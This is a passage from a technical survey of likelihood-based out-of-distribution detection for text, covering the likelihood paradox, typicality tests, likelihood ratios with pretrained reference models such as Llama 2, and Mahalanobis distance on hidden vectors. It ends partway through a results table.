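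Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. A few outliers were not responsible, because nearly the whole distribution of scores had moved. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five models left it almost unchanged. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time from a fixed list of values, much as GPT-2 predicts tokens. A reversal can therefore occur in discrete autoregressive models too.

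Nalisnick and colleagues explain Glow's behaviour using the variance of the data. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the model's density is highest. The derivation is a rough approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but they confirmed its prediction that moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raises the image's likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

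*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. Grammar and common phrases may be the equivalent in text, since a language model can learn them from almost any English.

Pixel variance has no direct equivalent in text, but entropy does. Caterini et al. (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of a dataset into two terms. For data from a distribution q, scored by a model p, the identity is

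average of ln p(x) = −KL(q, p) − entropy of q

This rearranges the earlier formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It shows that varied data get a lower average likelihood even from a model that matches them well. Suppose the ID data have an entropy of 100 nats and the model matches them perfectly, so their average log-likelihood is −100. OOD data with a divergence of 50 nats from the model but an entropy of only 40 would average −90, so they would look more familiar.

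The identity holds for text as well as images, and it helps explain why repetitive text can receive a high likelihood. Low entropy alone does not guarantee this, however. HANS also comes from a limited set of templates, yet its perplexity was high, presumably because its distribution differed so much from the model's that the divergence outweighed the low entropy. Reversals also occur in larger models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found one with raw likelihood in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on newsgroup posts, though differences in text length may have contributed.

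### Probable texts and typical texts

One explanation of the paradox is that the most probable outcome of a random process can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because any tail makes a sequence less probable. But the probability of that sequence is only 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so their total probability is about 0.13. About 97% of the time, the number of heads will be between 84 and 96.

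Nearly all of the probability therefore belongs to sequences that are individually less likely than 100 heads. Information theorists call such a collection the typical set. It contains the outcomes whose average negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the process:

| average of −ln p − entropy | ≤ ε

where the bars denote absolute value and ε is a small tolerance. For this coin, the entropy is 0.325 nats per toss, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.38. The sequence of 100 heads has 0.105 nats per toss and a perplexity of 1.11. A detector that flags only high perplexity would accept 100 heads as the most familiar result possible, although someone who saw it would have good reason to suspect a different coin.

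In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens with images. In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it. As evidence, they note that models trained on CIFAR-10 give high likelihoods to images resembling house numbers but never generate them.

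This argument applies readily to text, which, like a series of tosses, is a sequence of discrete events. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) treats language generators as discrete random processes, for which typicality has a clear definition. Its proposal assumes that people convey information at a fairly steady rate, in which case very predictable strings would be as unusual as very surprising ones. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that as a text generated by a language model grows longer, its log-perplexity under that model must approach the average entropy of the model's token predictions.

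The theorem compares a text's surprise with the entropy along that text, which can fall when the text repeats itself. After three copies of "and true is true", a language model has little uncertainty about a fourth, so both the entropy and the surprise are low, and the text might look typical by that standard. To flag it, a detector would have to compare the text's surprise with a fixed value, such as the average for the in-distribution data.

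Typicality fits the Antonym results well, since those texts were far more predictable than typical MNLI text. It does not explain the results for counterfactual reviews or spelling errors, whose perplexities largely overlapped with those of in-distribution texts.

### Densities depend on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the more basic objection that a density depends on how the data is represented. The same objects can rank differently by density under two representations that contain the same information.

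Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side length x, all squares have the same density, 1. Measured by area z = x², they follow the change-of-variables formula:

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 1 / (2x)

A square with a side of 0.1 metres now has a density of 5, and one with a side of 0.9 metres has 0.56. The small square looks nine times as regular, although neither the squares nor the machine has changed.

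Le Lan and Dinh prove that, even with a perfect density model, a reversible change of representation can make the densities follow almost any ranking of the data. Such a change can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same problem because they use the same densities. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound detector should give the same result whenever the information is the same.

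The proof does not apply directly to text. Replacing every text with a unique code number leaves its probability unchanged, because probabilities of discrete outcomes need no correction for stretched or compressed space. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but argue that other choices have a similar effect, because tokenisation, reducing words to their dictionary forms and the choice of language all affect which texts count as identical.

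For example, suppose 1% of the texts on a review site complain that a film was too long, in 1,000 equally common wordings, and 0.01% are an automatic notice that always has the same wording. Each wording of the complaint then has a probability of 0.00001, while the notice has a probability of 0.0001, which is ten times higher. If the developer grouped texts by meaning, the complaint would instead be a hundred times more probable than the notice.

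Perplexity also depends on the number of tokens, which is another arbitrary choice. The four tokens of "The film was dull" earlier totalled 7.60 nats and gave a perplexity of 6.7. If a tokeniser split the same sentence into six pieces with the same total probability, the perplexity would be 3.5. Token counts matter within a single model too, because tokenisers usually split rare words into several pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict from the earlier ones. A text full of unfamiliar names may therefore seem less surprising per token than per word.

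Le Lan and Dinh consider the ratio of two densities more promising, because the correction for a change of representation appears in both and cancels. This method still requires choosing the second distribution, which amounts to an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

### Errors in the model

The paradox may also have a simpler cause, model error, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If the true source of animal and vehicle photographs never produces house numbers, then the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. The likelihood criterion itself would then be sound.

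Le Lan and Dinh reply that this conclusion depends on the assumption that the two sources have no images in common. Even slight random noise in the pixels would make it possible for either source to produce any image. The assumption is harder to defend for text, since "I loved it" could be a film review or a restaurant review. No detector can determine the source from that sentence alone, however accurate its language model. The assumption is more plausible for longer texts, because a long restaurant review usually describes food or service in detail, which film reviews rarely do.

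*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives a separate reason to distrust a model's likelihoods far from its training data. Many different models can fit the same data, but ordinary training selects only one, and the others may disagree with it about unfamiliar inputs. Averaging several models should therefore help, but averaging five Glow models did not, perhaps because models with the same design share the same errors.

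Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, place less blame on the model. The success of their outlier test, which is based on typical sets, suggested to them that likelihood can fail to detect outliers even when a model is well calibrated. They also examined energy-based image models, some of which do give outliers lower likelihoods. These models' densities at OOD points could still be inaccurate, so ranking outliers below familiar data does not prove that a model has learned the right distribution.

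The text results do not support a single cause. The simulation by Arora and colleagues shows that likelihood can be weak under semantic shift without any estimation error. In Length Mismatch, the average likelihood per token could mislead even if the model of MNLI were accurate. Such a model would give the first "and true is true" a tiny probability, but after several copies it could reasonably predict another, which would raise the average. Estimation error may still contribute to failures on naturally occurring OOD text.

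Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that, without assumptions about the OOD data, no method can guarantee better performance than chance. This limit holds whatever causes likelihood to miss unfamiliar text, because any useful detector accepts a large set of texts, and an OOD source could produce only texts from that set.

### Testing for typicality

If both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods are suspicious, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test for a batch of M inputs:

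1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training data, as an estimate of the model's entropy H.
2. Average the negative log-likelihood over the M new inputs.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Repeatedly draw batches of M inputs from held-out ID data and calculate the same difference for each.
5. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds 99% of those from the ID batches.

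For text, a developer would probably average the likelihood score per token so that length doesn't affect it. The test would then flag the Antonym set's low perplexities. It would help little with Negation, Word Overlap or Spelling Errors, where AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.45 indicate heavy overlap with the ID data.

The test also works poorly on small batches. With a Glow model trained on clothing pictures, it flagged 14% of batches of two handwritten digits and 8% of batches of two pictures of letters. With batches of ten, it flagged all of the digit batches and 69% of the letter batches, and with batches of 25 it flagged all of both. For the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten.

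Larger batches improve detection because their averages vary less. Suppose ID texts average 3.5 nats per token and OOD texts 3.0, and individual texts in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. A two-sided test that allows 1% false alarms will flag about 6% of single OOD texts. With batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1, and the test will flag about 99% of OOD batches.

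This gain is of little use to a dialogue system that must decide whether to answer a single request, because the surrounding requests may come from other users with other purposes. A developer could still use batches to check whether a day's messages as a whole have drifted from the training data.

Larger batches do not always help. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of letter images at every batch size they tabulated. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces, and their average likelihood was closer to the training average than that of the new faces. When two datasets have the same distribution of likelihoods, no threshold can separate them, whether the detector flags one end of the scale or both.

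## How does a likelihood ratio correct the score?

A second model can supply information that the likelihood under a single model lacks. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of a text under a model of OOD text by its probability under a model of ID text:

ratio(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The detector flags x when the ratio exceeds a threshold, so it no longer flags a text just for being improbable under both models.

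### The best possible test

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other score does better than the likelihood ratio when p_in and p_out are the true distributions. For example, if a developer is willing to flag 5% of ID texts by mistake, flagging the texts with the highest ratios catches the largest share of OOD texts possible within that limit.

The proof starts from a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate. Flagging a text x adds p_in(x) to the false-alarm rate and p_out(x) to the detection rate, so the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) measures the detections gained per unit of false alarms. The best strategy is to flag texts from the highest ratio down until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate must skip some texts above the cutoff and flag some below it. Flagging the skipped texts instead of those below the cutoff leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged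 and increases the detection rate.

For example, suppose a system can receive only four messages:

| Message | p_in | p_out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

When false alarms are limited to 5%, the ratio test flags B and catches half of all OOD messages. A likelihood test flags A first because it is the least probable message, and catches 2% of them. It cannot also flag B, because that would raise false alarms to 9%. A is rare in both sources, so its rarity is weak evidence of where it came from.

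Zhang and colleagues, who found the reversed likelihoods on newsgroup posts, say that likelihood alone performs poorly because it implicitly assumes a uniform p_out. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* therefore presents the ratio as a principled method rather than a repair to likelihood. It argues that some successful detectors, starting with Bishop's, already compared two datasets, and that the important differences between methods are in how they construct the second dataset.

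Detectors of AI-written text can make the same error when their scores omit the second density. The ideal score there divides a text's probability as AI writing by its probability as human writing. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, points out that a perplexity score keeps only a stand-in for the first probability and drops the second, so it misclassifies polished human prose as machine output. Smirnov measured how often various scores ranked formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, where 0.5 means no tendency either way. The rate was 0.675 for negative log-likelihood, and 0.328 and 0.454 for two detectors that adjust for how predictable such text usually is.

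The lemma's guarantee holds only for the true p_out, which developers seldom know. In practice, they use a reference model instead, which papers also call a background model or an OOD proxy. No detector can guarantee good results without assumptions about OOD data, and in a ratio method those assumptions come from the choice of reference model.

A classifier trained to separate ID from OOD examples can also estimate the ratio, without modelling either density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach for images. If the training set contains equal numbers of ID and OOD examples and the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being OOD, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. But the classifier needs OOD examples or a substitute for them, so the problem of choosing p_out remains.

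### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed their reference model for a problem in genetics. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will encounter species that were unknown when it was trained. Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, on fragments from 10 known classes of bacteria. They tested it on fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The LSTM's likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626.

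The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment. This share varies widely among bacteria, but it is a crude overall statistic, and an unknown species could get a high likelihood from a favourable share alone. Ren and colleagues call such general statistics "background" and the patterns specific to the ID data "semantic". For text, they suggest that frequent function words are background and content words are semantic. Arora and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, based on the labels, but both definitions lead to the same factorisation.

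Ren and colleagues trained the reference model on damaged copies of the ID data. They replaced randomly chosen letters in each training sequence with other letters, usually at a rate of 10% to 20%. This destroys much of the specific structure but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The reference model has the same design as the first model, and they sometimes trained it with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorisation.

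With the factorisation into background and semantic parts, the log ratio becomes

ln ratio = [ln p_ref − ln p_in] + [ln p_ref(semantic) − ln p_in(semantic)]

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the semantic part remains. (Ren and colleagues write the fraction the other way up, so low values indicate OOD data in their paper.)

The sentence "The film was dull" can illustrate the calculation. The second column below repeats its negative log-probabilities from the earlier example, and the third gives invented values for a reference model trained on damaged film reviews.

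| Token | ID model (nats) | Reference model (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.61 | 1.65 | −0.04 |
| film | 2.30 | 4.30 | −2.00 |
| was | 0.69 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| dull | 3.00 | 5.20 | −2.20 |
| Total | 7.60 | 11.90 | −4.30 |

The function words nearly cancel, and "film" and "dull" account for almost all of the difference. The total of −4.30 is the logarithm of the ratio, so the ID model gives the sentence about 74 times as high a probability as the reference model does.

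Ren and colleagues tested the method on DNA and images, but not on text. The first two rows use PixelCNN++, a successor to the PixelCNN image model.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

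In the clothing experiment, the likelihood mostly reflected how much of each picture was empty, with a correlation of 0.85. Handwritten digits leave most of the picture empty, which explains their high likelihoods. The ratio helped less on bacteria but still beat every other method in the comparison. The best of the others, adapted from an image detector, scored 0.697.

Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate intact from damaged ID data, which should estimate much the same ratio. It scored only 0.455 on the images and 0.635 on the DNA. They suggest that features useful for spotting damage may not help to recognise real OOD data. Damaged data therefore seem more useful for correcting a likelihood than as examples of OOD data.

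The method needs some tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the damage rate using OOD data different from the final test data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated OOD data can also be used for this.

### Word noise and dialogue systems

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They used LSTM language models for requests to dialogue systems. To add noise to the training requests, they gave each word a 0.5 probability of being replaced by a word drawn from one of three distributions. If "the" occurs 10,000 times in the training data and "alarm" occurs 100 times, uniform noise chooses both equally often, frequency noise chooses "the" 100 times as often as "alarm", and square-root noise chooses it 10 times as often.

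They also built a new test set, ROSTD, because earlier ones usually created OOD requests by leaving out some of the known classes. Annotators saw examples of every request type that an existing system supported, such as setting an alarm, and wrote sensible English sentences that fit none of them. Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The resulting 4,590 OOD sentences include "fix a pot of coffee" and "how much did I spend yesterday".

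The table shows AUROC on ROSTD and SNIPS. SNIPS is a set of requests in seven classes, and Gangal and colleagues withheld some of these classes from training.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, uniform noise | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, frequency noise | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, square-root noise | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood with labels | 0.974 | 0.852 |
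| Ratio with labels, frequency noise | 0.979 | 0.958 |
| Ratio with labels, square-root noise | 0.982 | 0.942 |

Gangal and colleagues write that the ratios "always outperform" the corresponding likelihoods. This is true on SNIPS, but on ROSTD two of the three label-free ratios had a lower AUROC than likelihood alone. All three also had a higher false-positive rate at 95% detection, ranging from 20.1% to 42.2%, compared with 18.9% for likelihood, although the smallest gap is well within the variation between runs. The ratios did better than likelihood on the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the texts with the highest OOD scores.

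The best type of noise also depended on the dataset. Square-root noise worked best on ROSTD and frequency noise on SNIPS, and a developer without OOD examples could not have known this in advance.

The scores "with labels" come from a generative classifier, which estimates the probability of a text for each label and combines the results:

p(x) = sum over y of p(x | y) × p(y)

Gangal and colleagues used one LSTM for all labels and gave it the label as an additional input. To score a request, they ran the LSTM once per label and weighted each result by the label's share of the training data. A request then gets a high likelihood only if it looks like at least one known class. Adding the label made a larger difference on ROSTD than the ratio did.

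MSP did poorly on ROSTD partly because the classes are uneven in size. Another score from the same kind of classifier, which measures how close the predicted probabilities are to the classes' shares of the training data, reached 0.958. The best label-free ratio reached 0.964, so its lead over this classifier-based score was much smaller than its lead over MSP.

### The pretrained model as the reference

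Developers who fine-tune a language model already have a candidate for the reference model, namely the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues divide its likelihood by that of the fine-tuned model:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The reasoning is that OOD inputs are usually meaningful language of a different kind from the in-distribution text. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens approximates language in general, so it should approximate p_out much better than a uniform distribution over all strings does.

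Suppose a developer compares an ID text with a repetitive OOD text, using the average negative log-probability per token:

| Text | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned minus pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID text | 2.1 | 3.4 | −1.3 |
| Repetitive OOD text | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The fine-tuned model assigns a higher likelihood to the OOD text than to the ID text, so its likelihood alone would wrongly flag the ID text. The pretrained model's likelihood alone would do the same. The log-likelihood ratio, which is the pretrained model's log-likelihood minus the fine-tuned model's, is higher for the OOD text and so flags the correct one. Repetition makes the OOD text easy for both models to predict, and the subtraction removes this shared effect, leaving the change from fine-tuning, which made only the ID text more probable.

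The difference in the table is ln S(x) divided by the number of tokens. If both texts have 20 tokens, ln S(x) is −26 for the ID text and +6 for the OOD text, so S(x) is about 5 × 10^−12 and 400, respectively.

This reference model also responds to changes of domain, which Ren's method is designed to ignore. A reference trained on damaged film reviews has learned the style of film reviews, so it finds an unfamiliar style about as surprising as the main model does. A pretrained model has no special familiarity with film reviews, and the background no longer cancels. Invented scores for the background tokens alone make the contrast clear:

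| Style of the text | Fine-tuned model | Damaged-data reference | Pretrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar style | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Subtracting the damaged-data reference gives 0 for both styles, while subtracting the pretrained reference gives −1.0 for film reviews and +0.2 for the unfamiliar style. With the pretrained reference, only features that ID text shares with language in general, such as basic grammar, still cancel.

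The choice between the two references should depend on which shifts make the classifier less accurate. A pretrained reference may produce many unnecessary warnings if the classifier labels Yelp reviews as accurately as film reviews. The damaged-data reference may fail to flag text from a new domain where accuracy collapses.

### Results with Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Mistral 7B and with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Developers can switch the additional weights off to get the pretrained likelihood without storing a second copy of the model, but they have to run each text through the model twice.

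In the first experiment, the ID data were posts from 20 Newsgroups. With film-review sentences from SST-2 as the OOD data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.008 with the likelihood score and 1.000 with the likelihood ratio. Using the ratio instead of likelihood also raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 1.000 on RTE and from 0.755 to 1.000 on IMDB.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of the ratio. Zhang and colleagues do not mention dividing the likelihood by length, and they attribute the near-zero scores to newsgroup posts being much longer than the OOD texts. Perplexity would have been a fairer baseline, as in the earlier comparison of IMDB with SST-2. It is also unclear which model computes the likelihood baseline, because the paper uses the same symbol first for a model of the ID data and later for the pretrained model.

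Differences in length may even help the ratio separate the datasets. Suppose fine-tuning on newsgroup posts made every English text easier to predict by 0.5 nats per token. Then ln S would be −150 for a 300-token post and −10 for a 20-token film-review sentence, so the ratio would separate them even though the model had learned nothing specific to newsgroups. The perfect score on IMDB reviews is better evidence because they are full paragraphs. Dividing ln S by length, as in the worked example, would remove the doubt about length.

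The experiments on dialogue requests are more informative because the requests are generally short. The experiments use ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150, which has requests in 150 classes and others that belong to none of them. Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods on the same splits. Their SNIPS split differs from the one Gangal and colleagues used, so the figures do not match the earlier table.

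| Method | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, likelihood | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Llama 7B, ratio | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Llama 13B, ratio | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Gangal and colleagues | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Method using labels | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The ratio improved on likelihood in all three datasets, and on SNIPS it even beat the label-based method of Podolskiy and colleagues (2021), which uses distances between hidden vectors. On CLINC150 it was clearly worse than that method, with a false-positive rate of 38.4% compared with 9.2% when the threshold was set for 95% detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 150 labels contain a lot of information that the ratio does not use. Nearly doubling the size of the model did not help.

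### Spam and the limits of the reference model

Spam detection tests the assumption that OOD text resembles ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only on genuine messages and treated spam as OOD. For the variant in the last column, they also fine-tuned the reference model on spam.

| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with spam-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
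| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio was much better on two of the datasets, but on SMS messages likelihood scored higher, at 0.960 to the ratio's 0.866. The gap was wider with the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.957 to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues explain that SMS spam often contains misspellings meant to evade filters, which violates their assumption that OOD text resembles natural language. SpamAssassin messages contain technical email headers, which cause a similar problem.

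A misspelled message has a low likelihood under both models, so subtracting one score from the other can cancel the evidence that it is out-of-distribution. Suppose a genuine message has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token under the fine-tuned model and 4.2 under the pretrained one, a difference of −1.2. A spam message might have losses of 6.0 and 7.5, because fine-tuning on text messages also raised the likelihood of odd spellings. Its difference of −1.5 would rank it as more in-distribution than the genuine message, although its likelihood is far lower. If spam messages in the SMS set are also longer than genuine ones, a likelihood that is not divided by length would have a further advantage over the ratio.

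Training the reference model on spam solved the problem, as expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the model then estimates p_out for the text the system will receive. But a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, scored 0.997 on SMS when trained on the same kind of examples. A developer who has representative spam therefore gains little from using two language models.

### Questions and answers

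Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect questions outside a fine-tuned model's specialism. Because questions are often short and give a detector little text to use, the researchers let the model answer first. When MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. The researchers hoped that such odd answers would reveal when a question was outside the model's specialism.

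They compared four ratios, each dividing the pretrained model's probability by the fine-tuned model's. One uses the question q alone, one the answer a alone, one both together, and one the answer given the question. The last follows from two of the others:

S(a | q) = S(q, a) / S(q)

The table shows AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models when the OOD questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

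| ID questions | Question only | Answer only | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

The answer-only ratio had the highest AUROC in only three of the 18 combinations of ID data, OOD data and model size, all with the legal model, so the full results do not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently outperforms the others. The ratio for the answer given the question was usually best for mathematics, and the ratio for the question alone was always best for medicine.

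The answer-only ratio is the safest choice. Its lowest AUROC was 0.496, while each of the other ratios fell to 0.205 or below in at least one combination. A ratio with an AUROC far below 0.5 can still be useful if a developer reverses it, but the developer would need OOD examples to know that. Even the answer-only ratio was close to guessing on some of the mathematics tests, and the system must generate an answer before it can use this ratio to decide whether to reject the question.

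### Smaller and newer models

*Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection Without In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used the pretrained-to-fine-tuned ratio, computed with GPT-2, as a baseline. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ratio did worse than the paper's own method, which uses contrastive learning to train a model to place similar texts close together in its internal space and dissimilar ones further apart.

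Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the language model and its training data. When they reran the method of Jin and colleagues, it reached 0.990 on ROSTD, 0.963 on SNIPS and 0.902 on CLINC150, slightly below the Llama ratio each time. Because that method was designed for much smaller models, the comparison shows that the ratio works well with Llama but doesn't show that it would beat contrastive learning at the same size. The similar results for 7 and 13 billion parameters suggest that any benefit from size levels off.

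A larger pretraining corpus could create a different problem, because the ID texts may be in it. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes a way to use the same two models to detect whether a text was in the pretraining data. It relies on the observation that fine-tuning on new text from the same domain greatly reduces the perplexity of unseen texts but hardly changes that of texts that were in the pretraining data. If this also holds for fine-tuning on a developer's own data, the perplexity of ID texts from the pretraining corpus would drop only slightly, and these texts could resemble OOD text. The public datasets are old enough that some of their texts may have been in Llama 2's corpus, yet the scores on them were high, which suggests that this was not a serious problem for that model.

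There appear to be few replications on newer models, and the Llama 2 results may not carry over to all of them. Many current models have been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Such a model may no longer approximate language in general, so a developer should use the version from before that training as the reference if it is available.

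## Is density better measured inside the model?

Perplexity and likelihood ratios score a text by how predictable its tokens are. Before making a prediction, a network also turns the text into hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent it. A developer can fit a density to these vectors instead. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, a hidden vector has 768 numbers however long the text is. Texts with similar meanings also tend to get similar vectors, even when they share few words. A density over vectors might therefore depend less on length and exact wording than token likelihood does.

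### From vectors to a distance

The usual choice of density is a Gaussian, or normal distribution, with one centre for each class. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used it to find unsupported requests to dialogue systems. This is the label-based method that did better than the Llama ratio on CLINC150. It has five steps:

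1. Run the classifier on every training text and keep one hidden vector for each, usually from one of the last layers.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. This matrix records how much each number varies within a class and which numbers vary together. All classes share it.
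4. For a new text with the vector h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.
5. Flag the text if this distance exceeds a threshold chosen on held-out ID texts.

The score in step 4 is

d²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If the training texts have no labels, a developer can use a single mean for all of them.

Ranking texts by this distance is the same as ranking them by a Gaussian log-likelihood. In n dimensions, the log density of h under class c is

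ln p(h | c) = −½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − ½ ln det Σ − (n/2) ln 2π

The last two terms are the same for every text, and also for every class because the classes share Σ. So the squared distance is −2 times the log density under the nearest class, plus a constant.

Suppose that a film-review classifier produced vectors of only two numbers. Four favourable training reviews have the vectors (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (6, 0.5) and (6, −0.5), so their mean is (4, 0). Four unfavourable reviews form the same pattern around (−4, 0). Every vector differs from its class mean by 2 in the first number and by 0.5 in the second, so the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the two numbers do not vary together. The squared distance then simplifies to

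d² = (difference in first number)² / 4 + (difference in second number)² / 0.25

The table compares two new texts, both closest to the favourable mean.

| Vector | Straight-line distance to (4, 0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Log density (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | −2.96 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 16 | −9.84 |

The second text is closer to the mean in a straight line, but it is four standard deviations away in a direction where the training reviews hardly vary. The log densities differ by 6.88 nats, half the difference between the squared distances measured in standard deviations, so the second text's density is nearly 1,000 times lower.

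Stretching or rotating the vectors would not change these distances, because the covariance would change to match. A nonlinear transformation could change them, and moving from one layer of a network to another is usually nonlinear. Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on the representation therefore applies more directly to hidden vectors, which are continuous, than to tokens.

### Ratios, neighbours and energy

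In 2022, Ren and a partly different team carried the likelihood ratio over to hidden vectors, for models that summarise or translate. Their relative Mahalanobis distance uses a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of background text:

relative distance = d²(h) to the ID Gaussian − d²(h) to the background Gaussian

Up to a constant, this is twice the logarithm of p_out(h)/p_in(h), with the background Gaussian as the reference model.

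Nearest-neighbour distance scales all vectors to the same length and measures how far a new one is from its k-th closest training vector. It doesn't assume that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, so it can handle clusters of any shape, but the developer has to choose k and store the training vectors.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the raw numbers z that a classifier produces just before the softmax:

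energy(x) = −ln[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Higher energy suggests OOD text. The softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw numbers, but the energy also depends on their size. For example, raw numbers of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 0.993 and an energy of −10.0, while 3 and −2 give the same probability but an energy of −3.0. MSP would therefore give the two texts the same score, but the energy score would rank the second as less familiar.

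### New requests in dialogue systems

Podolskiy and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with MSP and the likelihood ratio of Gangal and colleagues on the same three collections of requests. They computed the ratio with LSTMs and the other two scores with several classifiers, including RoBERTa and a CNN, a simpler type of network that starts from fixed word vectors. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
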